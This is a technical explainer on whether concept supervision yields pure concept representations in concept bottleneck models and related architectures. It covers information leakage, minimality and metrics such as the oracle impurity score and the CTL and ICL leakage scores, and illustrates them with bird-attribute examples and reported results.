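# Does supervision on concept labels guarantee pure concept representations in neural networks?

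## What are concept supervision and a pure concept representation?

Concept supervision trains a neural network so that a designated part of it predicts labels for properties that people can name, such as "has black wings" or "the digit is a 4". Its appeal is that if one unit stands for black wings, a person can read the unit's value, compare it with the photograph and correct it when it is wrong. That use assumes that the unit carries information about black wings and nothing else. Training on labels reliably makes a representation (the number or numbers that the network holds for a concept) predict its concept, but does not by itself keep other information out of the representation.

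### The concept bottleneck model

Systems that predict named attributes first and the answer second go back at least to 2009, when researchers used them to recognise faces and animals. Networks trained to go straight from pixels to the answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and most later work builds on their version, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). One of the two datasets they used contains 11,788 bird photographs. The task is to name the species, out of 200, and each photograph also has 112 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

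A CBM consists of a concept encoder g and a label predictor f. The encoder takes the photograph x and produces 112 values, one per attribute. The label predictor takes only those values and produces the species, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Such a model is easy to build, because Koh and colleagues only resize one layer of an ordinary image network to 112 units and add a penalty for each unit that departs from its label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still justifies CBMs on the grounds that the prediction depends on the image only through the predicted concepts, so a user can follow the decision and intervene.

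The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as black-winged. An encoder that recognised crows by the beak alone would therefore get the wing label right.

The two halves can learn separately or together, and the choice matters for everything that follows. In independent training, the encoder learns from photographs and concept labels while the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and the species, and the two meet only at test time. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, in the same way, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

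task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where the task loss measures errors on the species, the concept losses measure errors on the attributes, and λ sets how much an attribute error costs relative to a species error. As λ shrinks to zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no concept training. As λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. For the birds, Koh and colleagues picked λ = 0.01, the setting with the best species accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

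Only joint training lets species prediction errors adjust the encoder, which shifts the concept values towards whatever helps predict the species. Independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and a standard network 17.5%. The joint model also had the lowest concept error of the three CBMs, 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two. Neither score measures what else the concept values might encode.

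### What passes through the bottleneck

The encoder's output for an attribute is a logit, a score with no upper or lower bound. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, and rounding the probability gives 0 or 1. A CBM can pass the label predictor the logit, the probability (a soft representation) or the rounded value (a hard representation). For example, if two photographs of black-winged birds have logits of 2 and 4, their soft values are 0.88 and 0.98, and their hard values are both 1. The hard representation contains only a yes or no, whereas the other two can vary among birds that share the same label, and that variation can correlate with something other than wings.

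*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different terminology, reserving "hard CBM" for models that are both independently trained and binary, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained ones. Its comparisons of hard and soft models therefore change the training regime as well as the representation.

A network can also represent each concept with a vector. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) compute two vectors for each concept from the photograph, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. The network uses both vectors to compute a probability p that the concept is present, then passes on the mixture p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector). The researchers designed this method for incomplete concept sets, whose labels leave out something the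 task requires, because using a single number per concept reduces accuracy there. They also consider it an advantage that the vectors capture meaning beyond the concept labels. By the standard of purity this is a defect, and the same disagreement recurs throughout the literature.

An intervention corrects a concept at test time. Somebody who can see the bird replaces the predicted value with the true one, and the label predictor recomputes the species. With hard or soft representations, the new value is 0 or 1. No finite logit corresponds to certainty, so for logits Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 5th percentile of its values on the training data if the attribute is absent and to the 95th if it is present. They also correct all the wing-colour attributes together, because a person who looks at the wing will report its colour rather than answer a series of yes-or-no questions. In a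 concept embedding model, the user overwrites the predicted probability p. If the model gave black wings a probability of 0.1 and the wings are black, setting p to 1 replaces a mixture that was 90% the "absent" vector with the "present" vector alone. That vector is still computed from the photograph, so the intervention doesn't remove any other information it holds about the photograph.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that interventions can serve as hints as well as corrections. For example, a radiologist can tell the model about a bone spur using a shared vocabulary. Both kinds of intervention change a value inside the model and imply nothing about what would happen if someone changed a real bird's color. Koh and colleagues wrote that an intervention's validity depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones,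 and they proposed using concept accuracy to estimate that alignment. In a footnote, they noted that a skewed test set can let a model score well through spurious correlations. Most of the later criticism concerns the use of concept accuracy as an estimate of alignment.

### Other routes to one concept per part

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) align the axes of a layer's activation space with concepts instead of adding a prediction step. The space has one axis per unit. Whitening shifts and rescales the activations so that every axis has mean zero and variance one and no two axes correlate. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so Chen and colleagues rotate the axes until example images of each concept have the highest possible average value along the axis assigned to it. The network learns its main task with the rotation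 held fixed, and every 20 batches an update to the rotation brings the axes closer to the concept examples. Those examples can come from a separate dataset, so the bird photographs would need no attribute labels. Axes with no assigned concept still feed the rest of the network.

The method removes correlation, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) point out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, even though the number determines the square.

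Another family of methods tries to make each part of a representation capture one property, without naming the properties in advance. These methods assume that a few underlying factors of variation, such as the shape, colour and position of an object in an image, generated the data. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each part corresponds to one such factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition. The shared intuition is that a change in one factor should change one part of the representation.

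The standard tool is the variational autoencoder. A plain autoencoder passes its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct the input from that layer's output, called the code. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that the narrow layer prevents simple copying and forces a compact description. The variational version adds noise to the code and penalises codes that stray from a fixed reference distribution, usually a bell curve with independent coordinates. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), without the penalty the network could place each input's codes in a small region far from the others, leaving the space between them fragmented. The variants that Locatello and colleagues compare all further encourage the parts of the code to be statistically independent. Training uses no concept labels, so nothing ties a given part to a concept such as wing colour.

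### Accurate, pure and minimal

Mutual information and AUC (area under the curve) help define a clean representation. The mutual information between A and B is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where the entropy H measures uncertainty in bits or nats. If half of the birds have black wings, the wing label has an entropy of one bit. A representation that fully determines the label shares one bit with it, and an irrelevant representation shares none. AUC is cruder but easier to compute. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. To test what information a representation contains, we can train a small classifier to predict a concept from it and measure the classifier's AUC.

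The weakest requirement is that the representation predicts its own concept accurately, which is what the concept loss in a CBM rewards. Accurate prediction does not show that the encoder detected the concept itself. Heidemann (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, warns that when two concepts are highly correlated, a model can predict one with high test accuracy by using the other as a proxy.

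A concept representation is pure if it predicts the other labelled concepts about as well as its own true label does. Anything it predicts beyond that is impurity. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) use the true label as the baseline in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* because real concepts are seldom independent. They found the labels in the bird data to be highly correlated, for example. For concepts that are independent, Mahinpei and colleagues gave an informal test, in which a pure unit should have an AUC near 1.0 for its own concept and near 0.5 for all the others.

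A test of purity has to account for correlation between the concepts themselves. Suppose that 50 of 100 birds have black wings, that 40 of those 50 also have black bills, and that 10 of the remaining 50 do. The true wing label alone predicts the bill with an AUC of 0.8, so a pure wing representation should also reach about 0.8 on bills. A representation that reaches 0.95 contains information about bills that the wing label lacks. If the AUC falls to 0.5, the representation must have lost information about wings, because anything that determines whether the wings are black predicts the bill with an AUC of at least 0.8. Zero correlation between representations is therefore the wrong target when the concepts are correlated, because accurate representations of them must be correlated too.

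Disentanglement research faced the same problem. Its methods mostly assumed independent factors, and *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that, even with full supervision, no encoder can place correlated factors in independent parts of a representation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) argues against encoding factors that always vary together, such as foot size and body height, in a single shared part, because the purpose of separating them was to examine and control each one by itself. The 2021 paper proposes conditional independence as the better goal, meaning that once the true value of a factor is known, the part that encodes it should provide no further information about the other parts.

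Minimality extends this condition to the whole input. Once the wing label is known, a minimal representation of black wings reveals nothing more about the photograph. Formally, I(Z; X | C) = 0, where Z is the representation, X is the photograph and C is the label. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) apply this standard to CBMs and object that the training objective doesn't require it. A unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) define disentanglement in a way that still applies when factors are dependent. Their definition amounts to the same requirement, that each variable be sufficient for its factor and minimal.

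A minimal representation has no impurity, because any information in it about bills would have to come from the photograph. But a representation can have no impurity without being minimal. For example, if the wing unit also records whether the bird faces left or right, and the direction is unrelated to all 112 attributes, tests against the other labels will detect no impurity even though the unit is not minimal. Minimality is also not useful without accuracy, since a unit that outputs the same number for every photograph is minimal.

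Leakage is information in a concept representation that the concept's true label does not contain. Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Interconcept leakage is extra information about the other concepts, which is impurity expressed in bits. Task leakage is extra information about the final answer, as when the wing representation shares more mutual information with the species than the wing label does. Purity can miss task leakage because it compares only labelled concepts, and the risk is greatest when the concept set is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* includes a test on photographs of celebrities with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six such labels have only 64 combinations, so a label predictor could tell all 256 classes apart only by using information that the labels do not contain.

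## Why does predicting a concept not keep other information out?

The concept loss penalizes a representation for containing too little information about its own concept, but not for containing information about the rest of the photograph.

### What the concept loss rewards

For a yes-or-no attribute the concept loss is usually cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 1 on the correct answer costs nothing, 0.9 costs 0.105 nats, and 0.5 costs 0.693 nats, which is one bit. Averaged over many photographs, the loss cannot fall below H(C | Z), the uncertainty about the label C that remains for someone who knows the representation Z. Since I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C | Z), it follows that

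I(Z; C) ≥ H(C) − average concept loss.

Training cannot change H(C), the entropy of the label, so every reduction in the loss raises the lower bound on the information Z holds about its concept. Almudévar and colleagues derive this bound and conclude that the concept loss pushes Z towards being sufficient, meaning Z holds everything the photograph reveals about the concept.

Sufficiency leaves the rest of Z open. The total information that Z holds about the photograph X has two parts:

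I(Z; X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C).

The identity holds because the encoder computes Z from the photograph alone. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, uses it for ordinary classifiers, with the task label in place of the concept, and treats I(Z; X | C) as excess information that a good representation should discard. A representation is minimal when this excess is zero. The concept loss depends only on how well the model predicts C from Z, so it pushes I(Z; C) up but has no term that reduces the excess.

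Two hypothetical encoders both have a concept loss of zero, though only one keeps other information out. The first outputs a single number, 1 for black wings and 0 otherwise. The second outputs a long list whose first entry is that same number and whose remaining entries are a copy of the photograph, and the model computes the probability of black wings from the first entry only. The second encoder is the worst case that Almudévar and colleagues warn of.

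Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had found the same gap in classifiers generally. They call a variable a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the label, as the direction a bird faces might be. They prove that a sufficient representation can hold no more information about a nuisance than its excess information about the input, and that for some nuisance it always holds nearly that much. When the input determines the label, a sufficient representation therefore ignores every nuisance only if it is minimal. An information bottleneck adds a term to the loss that limits the representation's information about the input. Almudévar and colleagues have added such a term to CBMs, as have Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*.

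The lack of a penalty allows a network to keep excess information but does not require it to, and Achille and Soatto also give reasons to expect some compression. Narrow layers and noise injected during training discard information. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, limits how much the network's weights store about the training data, which in turn limits what its representations hold about each input. So we can conclude from the loss that labels do not guarantee purity, but not that any particular network is impure.

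### When labels would be enough

The encoder that copies the photograph needs room for the copy. A single probability has much less room, and the concept loss acts on its exact value. Consider one sigmoid output that learns from concept labels alone, with no task. Suppose that among birds whose photographs look like x, a share p have black wings. If the model outputs q, its expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

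which has its only minimum at q = p. A loss with this property is called proper, and *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on the same uniqueness for cross-entropy with any number of classes. The best possible output is thus P(C = 1 | x), the probability of the concept given the photograph.

If every photograph shows for certain whether the wings are black, that probability is always 0 or 1 and the best output equals the label. The output then cannot vary among birds that share a label, so the excess is zero. In this idealised case, concept labels do guarantee a pure and even minimal representation. The guarantee concerns what the output contains, not how the network computes it, so even the encoder that recognises crows by their beaks would qualify if its output always matched the label. Fischer's analysis shows that a representation can hold all the available information about a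 label, and nothing else, only when the input determines the label.

Photographs are often less clear than that. In the earlier example, half of the birds have black wings, and black bills occur in 80% of the black-winged birds and 20% of the others. Suppose the wing is out of view in half of the photographs, regardless of its colour, and the bill always shows. When the wing is in view, the best output is 1 or 0. When it is out of view, the bill is the only clue, and the best output is 0.8 for a black bill and 0.2 for any other. Among the birds whose wings are out of view, the "black wings" output is therefore enough to tell whether the bill is black.

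Over all the photographs, a classifier that sees only this output can predict black bills with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for one that sees only the true wing label. The output holds 2 bits of information about the photograph, of which 0.64 concern the label and 1.36 are excess. An encoder could avoid the impurity by ignoring bills and answering 0.5 whenever the wing is out of view, but its average concept loss would be 0.35 nats instead of 0.25, so the concept loss favours impurity here.

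Rounding helps only partly. If the model rounds 0.8 up to 1 and 0.2 down to 0, the hard value still depends on the bill whenever the wing is out of view, and it predicts black bills with an AUC of 0.9. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with hard values as free of leakage by definition, and they measured leakage scores close to zero for such models. This works when the rounded values match the true labels, but not when the encoder's mistakes depend on another concept, as they do here.

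Whether a concept is ambiguous also depends on the network. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the true probability minimises a proper loss over all possible predictors, but the best predictor in a restricted family may not even be calibrated (a calibrated model is correct about 80% of the time when it reports 80%). A network too small to resolve a thin wing bar may have to rely on whatever else correlates with the label, much like a network given photographs that hide the wing.

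Even with perfectly clear photographs, training stops before it reaches the optimum, which would take an infinite logit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses linear classifiers whose training data a flat boundary separates without error. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, while the direction of the weights settles very slowly. Once it has settled, a photograph twice as far from the boundary as another has twice the logit, and further training increases both logits in proportion. Logits of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, while logits of 10 and 20 give probabilities that differ by less than 0.00005. Longer training therefore brings the two probabilities closer together while moving the two logits further apart.

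A model can leak even if its encoder never learned from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the surface where the classifier switches from no to yes, so the probability also carries information about the input's position relative to that surface. They call this unavoidable. The effect would disappear for unambiguous inputs at the exact optimum, but no actual training run reaches it.

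Vectors leave the most room for other information. If a model computes a concept's score as a weighted sum of 16 numbers, the vector of those numbers can move in 15 independent directions without changing the score. Information stored along those directions adds nothing to the concept loss, however long training runs. Concept embedding models can have the same problem because, as Parisini and colleagues note, the loss supervises the predicted probability and not the vectors that the label predictor receives.

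### What leakage costs and what it gains

Joint training can also encourage extra information in a concept representation, because that information lowers the joint loss whenever it reduces the task loss by more than λ times the amount it increases the concept loss. The following illustration uses numbers chosen for simplicity, not measurements from a trained model.

Suppose that the species depends on one fact that the concept labels lack, such as whether the bird has a crest, and that this fact is equally likely to be true or false. Without it the model can only guess between two species, at a task loss of 0.693 nats. Now let the wing unit signal the crest. For black-winged birds it outputs 1.0 if there is a crest and 0.95 if there is none, and for the others it outputs 0 or 0.05 in the same way. Every wing prediction stays on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy remains perfect.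 Half of the birds incur a concept loss of −ln 0.95 = 0.051 nats and the other half incur none, an average of 0.026. If the label predictor reads the signal perfectly, the task loss falls from 0.693 to zero. Leaking therefore pays as long as

λ × 0.026 < 0.693,

that is, until λ is about 27.

In principle, no finite λ excludes leakage, because the unit can leak the same information through a smaller gap between its values. If it uses 1 and 0.999 instead of 1 and 0.95, the average concept loss is about 0.0005 nats, and leaking lowers the total loss until λ is nearly 1,400, rather than 27. A gap of size δ adds about δ/2 to the concept loss, so halving the gap roughly doubles the λ needed to prevent leakage through it.

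In practice, the trick works only if the label predictor responds sharply enough to small differences in the concept's score. To be 95% sure of the right species in each case, it must change its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds on one species against the other) by about 6 between the two signals. That takes a slope of about 120 if the gap between the signals is 0.05, and about 6,000 if the gap is 0.001. Gradient descent may never find weights that extreme, and the common penalty on large weights discourages them. Suppose that the log-odds can change by at most K per unit of the concept's score. A small gap δ then lowers the task loss by about Kδ/4 and raises the concept term of the total loss by about λδ/2, so it reduces the total only if λ is below K/2. As the gap widens, each further increase lowers the task loss by less and raises the concept term by more, so if the smallest gap doesn't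 reduce the total loss, no larger gap will. With K = 120, this kind of leakage would no longer reduce the total loss once λ passed 60.

Logits remove that protection. The unit can output logits of 10 and 15, which both give probabilities above 0.9999, and a slope of about 1.2 per unit of logit is enough to tell them apart with 95% confidence. The concept loss is so small that leaking would lower the total loss until λ passed 28,000. This fits the results of Parisini and colleagues, who found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and that raising λ reduced leakage less for logits than for probabilities.

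The λ of 0.01 used in the original bird experiments is far below all these thresholds. At that setting, the signal of 1.0 and 0.95 adds 0.00026 nats to the total loss and could reduce it by up to 2,700 times that amount. This comparison overstates the benefit in the bird experiments, because the full set of 112 attributes leaves little for an extra fact to add. Still, when λ is chosen for task accuracy, the concept labels do very little to keep other information out.

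### Routes to impurity

Other information can enter a concept representation in four ways: through ambiguous inputs, the task loss, missing concepts and correlations in the training data. Ambiguous inputs can let it in even without a task, so they can affect independent, sequential and joint models. The task loss affects the encoder only in joint training, but a label predictor trained sequentially can still learn to use any graded information in the encoder's outputs.

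How much a model can gain from leakage depends on what the concept labels leave out. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete when H(Y | all labels) > 0, meaning that someone who knew every concept label would still be unsure of the task label Y. Espinosa Zarlenga uses I(Y; X | all labels), which counts only the uncertainty that the photograph X could resolve. The difference matters when the task is noisy. For example, if two doctors would disagree about the same scan, leakage cannot remove all the uncertainty. I(Y; X | all labels) is also the most that information beyond the true labels can reduce the task loss, which is 0.693 nats in the crest example. If the labels leave out something the task requires, an accurate model has to get it from somewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore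 concludes, unlike most of the field, that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

Extra information in the concept scores can improve label prediction even when the concept set is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true values of all 112 bird attributes, and it identified every species. But an encoder has to predict those attributes, and an error rate of 3% means three or four wrong attributes per photograph. If the wing unit also carries some information about the bill, the label predictor can still identify the species when the bill unit is wrong. Parisini and colleagues suggest that leakage between concepts may correct errors in this way. They also identify an overly simple label predictor as a cause of leakage. If a species has either black wings or a black bill but never both, a weighted sum of the two true labels cannot single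 it out. The encoder can detect the combination and shift the concept scores to convey it.

Correlated training data can cause impurity even when the extra information does not reduce the concept loss. Suppose that all the black-winged birds in the training set had black bills and none of the others did. An encoder that used only the bills would have the same concept loss as one that used the wings, so training on the labels would not favor either. The output would even pass a purity test on those photographs, because the two labels are identical. The fault would appear only on a bird that broke the pattern, such as a black-winged bird with a pale bill. When the correlation is weaker, the loss does favor the wings. With the 80% and 20% from the earlier example, relying on bills alone gives a loss of 0.5 nats per photograph, while relying on clearly visible wings gives a loss of zero. But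 a network that has learned both cues may still use the bill when the wing is hard to see.

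## How is purity measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Two CBMs can have the same concept and task accuracy but differ in what their concept values contain. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-drawn scenes of coloured solids, using soft concept values in both and changing only the weight λ on the concept loss. Both models predicted practically every concept and task label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model kept its task accuracy and the other's fell to about 33%. The original accuracy scores did not reveal this difference, so purity needs its own measure. Researchers have proposed several, and whether a model counts as pure can depend on the measure.

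### The oracle impurity score

The oracle impurity score (OIS) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues quantifies purity as they define it. For k concepts, the calculation has four steps.

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the true label of concept j from the model's representation of concept i, and record its AUC on held-out data. The results fill a k-by-k grid called the purity matrix. The diagonal shows how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the rest.
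2. Fill a second grid in the same way, using the true label of concept i in place of its representation. This is the oracle matrix, and it records how much the concepts reveal about each other anyway.
3. Subtract one grid from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result is called the Frobenius norm.
4. Multiply by 2/k. Two AUCs can differ by at most 0.5, so the norm is at most k/2 and the score lies between 0 and 1.

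Suppose a model has two concepts, wing colour and tail length, that are independent of each other. Each true label predicts itself with an AUC of 1 and the other with an AUC of 0.5. The model predicts both concepts perfectly, but its wing representation also predicts tail length with an AUC of 0.7, and its tail representation predicts wing colour with an AUC of 0.6. The differences from the oracle matrix are 0.2 and 0.1, so

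OIS = (2/2) × √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22.

Now take a model that leaks nothing. Its tail representation is perfect, and its wing representation contains no information about tails but predicts wing colour with an AUC of only 0.8. The only difference is 0.2, on the diagonal, so the OIS is 0.20. The two models have nearly the same score, although one holds too much information and the other too little. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended this, since they describe the score as covering information that a representation wrongly contains or lacks. A high OIS alone is therefore not evidence of leakage. Even a network whose units output pure noise, and so leak nothing, scores 0.45 with five independent concepts.

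The grid distinguishes inaccuracy, which appears as a shortfall on the diagonal, from impurity, which appears as an off-diagonal entry above its oracle value. It also shows leaks that barely change the OIS. With 112 concepts, if one representation perfectly predicts one unrelated concept, that adds a single difference of 0.5, which on its own would make the OIS 2 × 0.5/112, or 0.009. That is much less than the noise in the score. Squaring stops random errors in the AUCs from cancelling out, so if the AUCs are typically off by 0.02, even a perfectly pure model will score about 0.04.

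The method works whether a concept is represented by a vector or a single number, because the small networks accept either, and it doesn't require knowing how the data were generated. It also works for models trained without concept labels, once each concept has been matched to the part of the representation that predicts it best. However, the number of small networks grows with the square of the number of concepts, so the purity matrix alone would take 12,544 of them for the bird attributes.

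### Information spread over several representations

OIS examines one representation at a time, so it can miss information that is present only in a combination of them. Suppose two units each carry a random-looking bit, and the bits agree when the bird has a long tail and differ when it has a short one. The tail length can then be determined from the two units together, but neither unit alone helps predict it.

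The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same paper, measures information of this kind. A concept's niche is the set of representations whose correlation with the concept's true label exceeds a threshold β. A classifier learns to predict all the concepts from the whole bottleneck, and is then tested on each concept with that concept's niche hidden. If it still succeeds, representations outside the niche must hold information about the concept. The NIS is the resulting AUC, averaged over all concepts and over values of β from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining representations are useless for predicting the concepts, and 1 means that they suffice for perfect prediction.

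Unlike OIS, NIS does not subtract a baseline for concepts that are correlated in reality. In the running example, 80% of black-winged birds and 20% of the others have black bills, so the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. When β is below 0.6, each label belongs to the other's niche, which leaves nothing to predict from and gives an AUC of 0.5. When β is above 0.6, the wing label can be used to predict the bill, with an AUC of up to 0.8. Averaged over β, the NIS of the true labels can therefore be as high as 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. A NIS above 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what the true labels would score.

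### A test with a known answer

To check their scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built representations by hand, so they knew exactly what each one contained. They generated 3,000 examples with five correlated yes-or-no concepts and encoded them in two ways. The pure code represents each concept with a random number that depends only on whether that concept is present. The number is between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent.

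The impure code uses the same two ranges but divides each into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts. A value of 0.951, in the lowest slot of the upper range, means the number's own concept is present and the other four are absent. Anyone who knows the scheme can read all five concepts from any one of the five numbers. The two codes are identical when their values are rounded to 0 or 1.

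The OIS was 4.7% for the pure code and 22.6% for the impure one. The NIS rose less, from 66.3% to 72.4%, but the difference was still statistically significant. Four standard disentanglement metrics hardly changed. The mutual information gap was 99.93% for both codes, and SAP and R⁴ also showed no significant difference. DCI disentanglement fell from 99.99% to 99.50%, a significant drop but too small to suggest that every concept could be predicted from every number in the impure code.

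The reasons differ from metric to metric. The mutual information gap is calculated by finding the two parts of a representation that share the most information with a concept and taking the difference between those two amounts. In the impure code every part determines every concept, so the gap should be zero. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the failure came from the information estimate, which is sensitive to its settings. The number of histogram bins probably accounts for the whole failure. They used 20 bins between 0 and 1, so each bin is 0.05 wide, exactly the width of each of the two code ranges. All 16 slots of a range therefore fall into one bin, which removes the leaked information before the gap is calculated.

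DCI disentanglement measures how much each part of a representation matters for predicting each concept. A predictor that sees all five numbers can read each concept from its own number with a simple threshold, so it gains little from the hidden copies in the other numbers. SAP compares how well the two best parts predict a concept, typically with a linear model, which cannot decode the slots. R⁴ uses a non-linear model, but counts a link between a concept and a number only to the extent that each predicts the other. The bill label shifts the wing number by a few hundredths at most, so the label hardly predicts that number. All of these metrics test whether each concept has a main location in the representation. Every concept has one in both codes, and the leak consists of extra copies in small variations of the other numbers.

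OIS passed the test, but it missed most of the leak. Because the researchers built in a correlation between concepts, the true label of one concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A network that decoded the slots perfectly would raise all 20 off-diagonal entries from 0.58 to 1, for an OIS of about 75%. The measured value was less than a third of that, presumably because a briefly trained network with 32 hidden units cannot separate slots that are 0.003 wide. The researchers found that the score settled once the small networks had at least 32 hidden units, but they checked this on trained CBMs, whose leaks may be easier to read than a code designed to hide them. A low OIS therefore doesn't rule out leakage that a stronger network might detect.

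### Leakage scores from information theory

OIS also does not take the task into account, so it can miss leaked information that helps predict the task label. For example, the wing unit described earlier also signals whether the bird has a crest, which determines the species but has no concept label. The unit predicts the labelled concepts no better than it should, so its OIS is zero. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage about the task more important than leakage between concepts, and they propose two scores to cover both.

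The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept ĉ and its true label c reveal about the task label y:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

In the crest example, the two species are equally likely, so H(y) is one bit. The wing label shares no information with the species and the wing unit shares one bit, which gives the maximum CTL of 1. A model's score is the average over its concepts. Like OIS, this average can hide one bad unit among many, so Parisini and colleagues also report a score for each concept. In one comparison on simple drawn shapes, two models had about equal leakage on one concept but differed widely on others.

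The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of predicted concepts with the same pairs of true labels:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Dividing by the entropies is meant to keep ICL between 0 and 1, and this works for variables with a fixed set of values. But the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and depends on the variable's units, so for soft values and logits the scale of ICL depends on how the software estimates entropy.

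ICL also differs from OIS in that it compares one prediction with another, not with a true label. Suppose the wing unit and the bill unit both rise slightly when the bird faces left. Neither has gained any information about the other's concept, and the OIS stays at zero. But the two units now share information that their labels don't, so the ICL rises. ICL can detect some information that purity leaves out because purity is a comparison with labels, but a positive ICL doesn't prove that one unit contains another's concept.

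CTL sets negative values to zero, so a representation that is merely inaccurate scores zero. This separates leakage from poor learning better than OIS does, but the separation is incomplete because CTL measures a net amount. For example, a wing unit that loses 0.2 bits of its label's information about the species, but gains 0.2 bits about the species from other sources, has a CTL of zero.

Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids the fixed bins that hid the leak in the hand-made test. But the bias of these estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so the scores of a 16-dimensional concept vector and a yes-or-no label are not comparable. For concept embedding models, the researchers therefore drop the baseline and compare the vectors of one model only with those of another.

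### Testing the scores against each other

Parisini and colleagues compared their scores, CTL and ICL, with OIS and NIS in three ways. The first comparison used three pairs of models, including the pair at the start of this section. The models in each pair had nearly equal accuracy but behaved differently when true concepts replaced the predicted ones. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in every pair. OIS varied so much when recalculated for the same model that its confidence intervals were too wide to show which model was leakier. NIS tended to rate the less leaky model as leakier.

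They then scored hard CBMs, which they assume to be free of leakage. CTL and ICL were close to zero, but OIS was about as high as for the leaky models in the pairs, and NIS was higher still. This is weaker evidence against OIS than it seems, because OIS is supposed to rise when a model predicts its concepts inaccurately, and rounded values can be impure too, as the hidden-wing example showed. But the models for the simpler datasets made few mistakes, so random error in the AUCs probably explains much of their high OIS.

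In the broadest comparison, the researchers trained soft and logit CBMs on each of eight datasets with many values of λ and measured an intervention score. This score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives true concepts. A large score means that the model's label predictor had learned to use something other than the concepts. The table gives the correlation of each leakage score with the intervention score, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

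| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy number data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75* | 0.69* | 0.49 |
| Toy number data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54* | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Drawn 2D shapes, independent concepts | 0.83* | 0.68* | 0.70* |
| Drawn 2D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67* | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Drawn 3D scenes, independent concepts | 0.84* | 0.86* | 0.82* |
| Drawn 3D scenes, correlated concepts | 0.79* | 0.69* | 0.70* |
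| Bird photographs | 0.72* | 0.67* | 0.44 |
| Skin lesion images | 0.49* | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation is significant on all eight, while that of OIS is significant on three. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS, but the table supports this less strongly for ICL, whose correlation is slightly lower than that of OIS on three datasets and significant on five.

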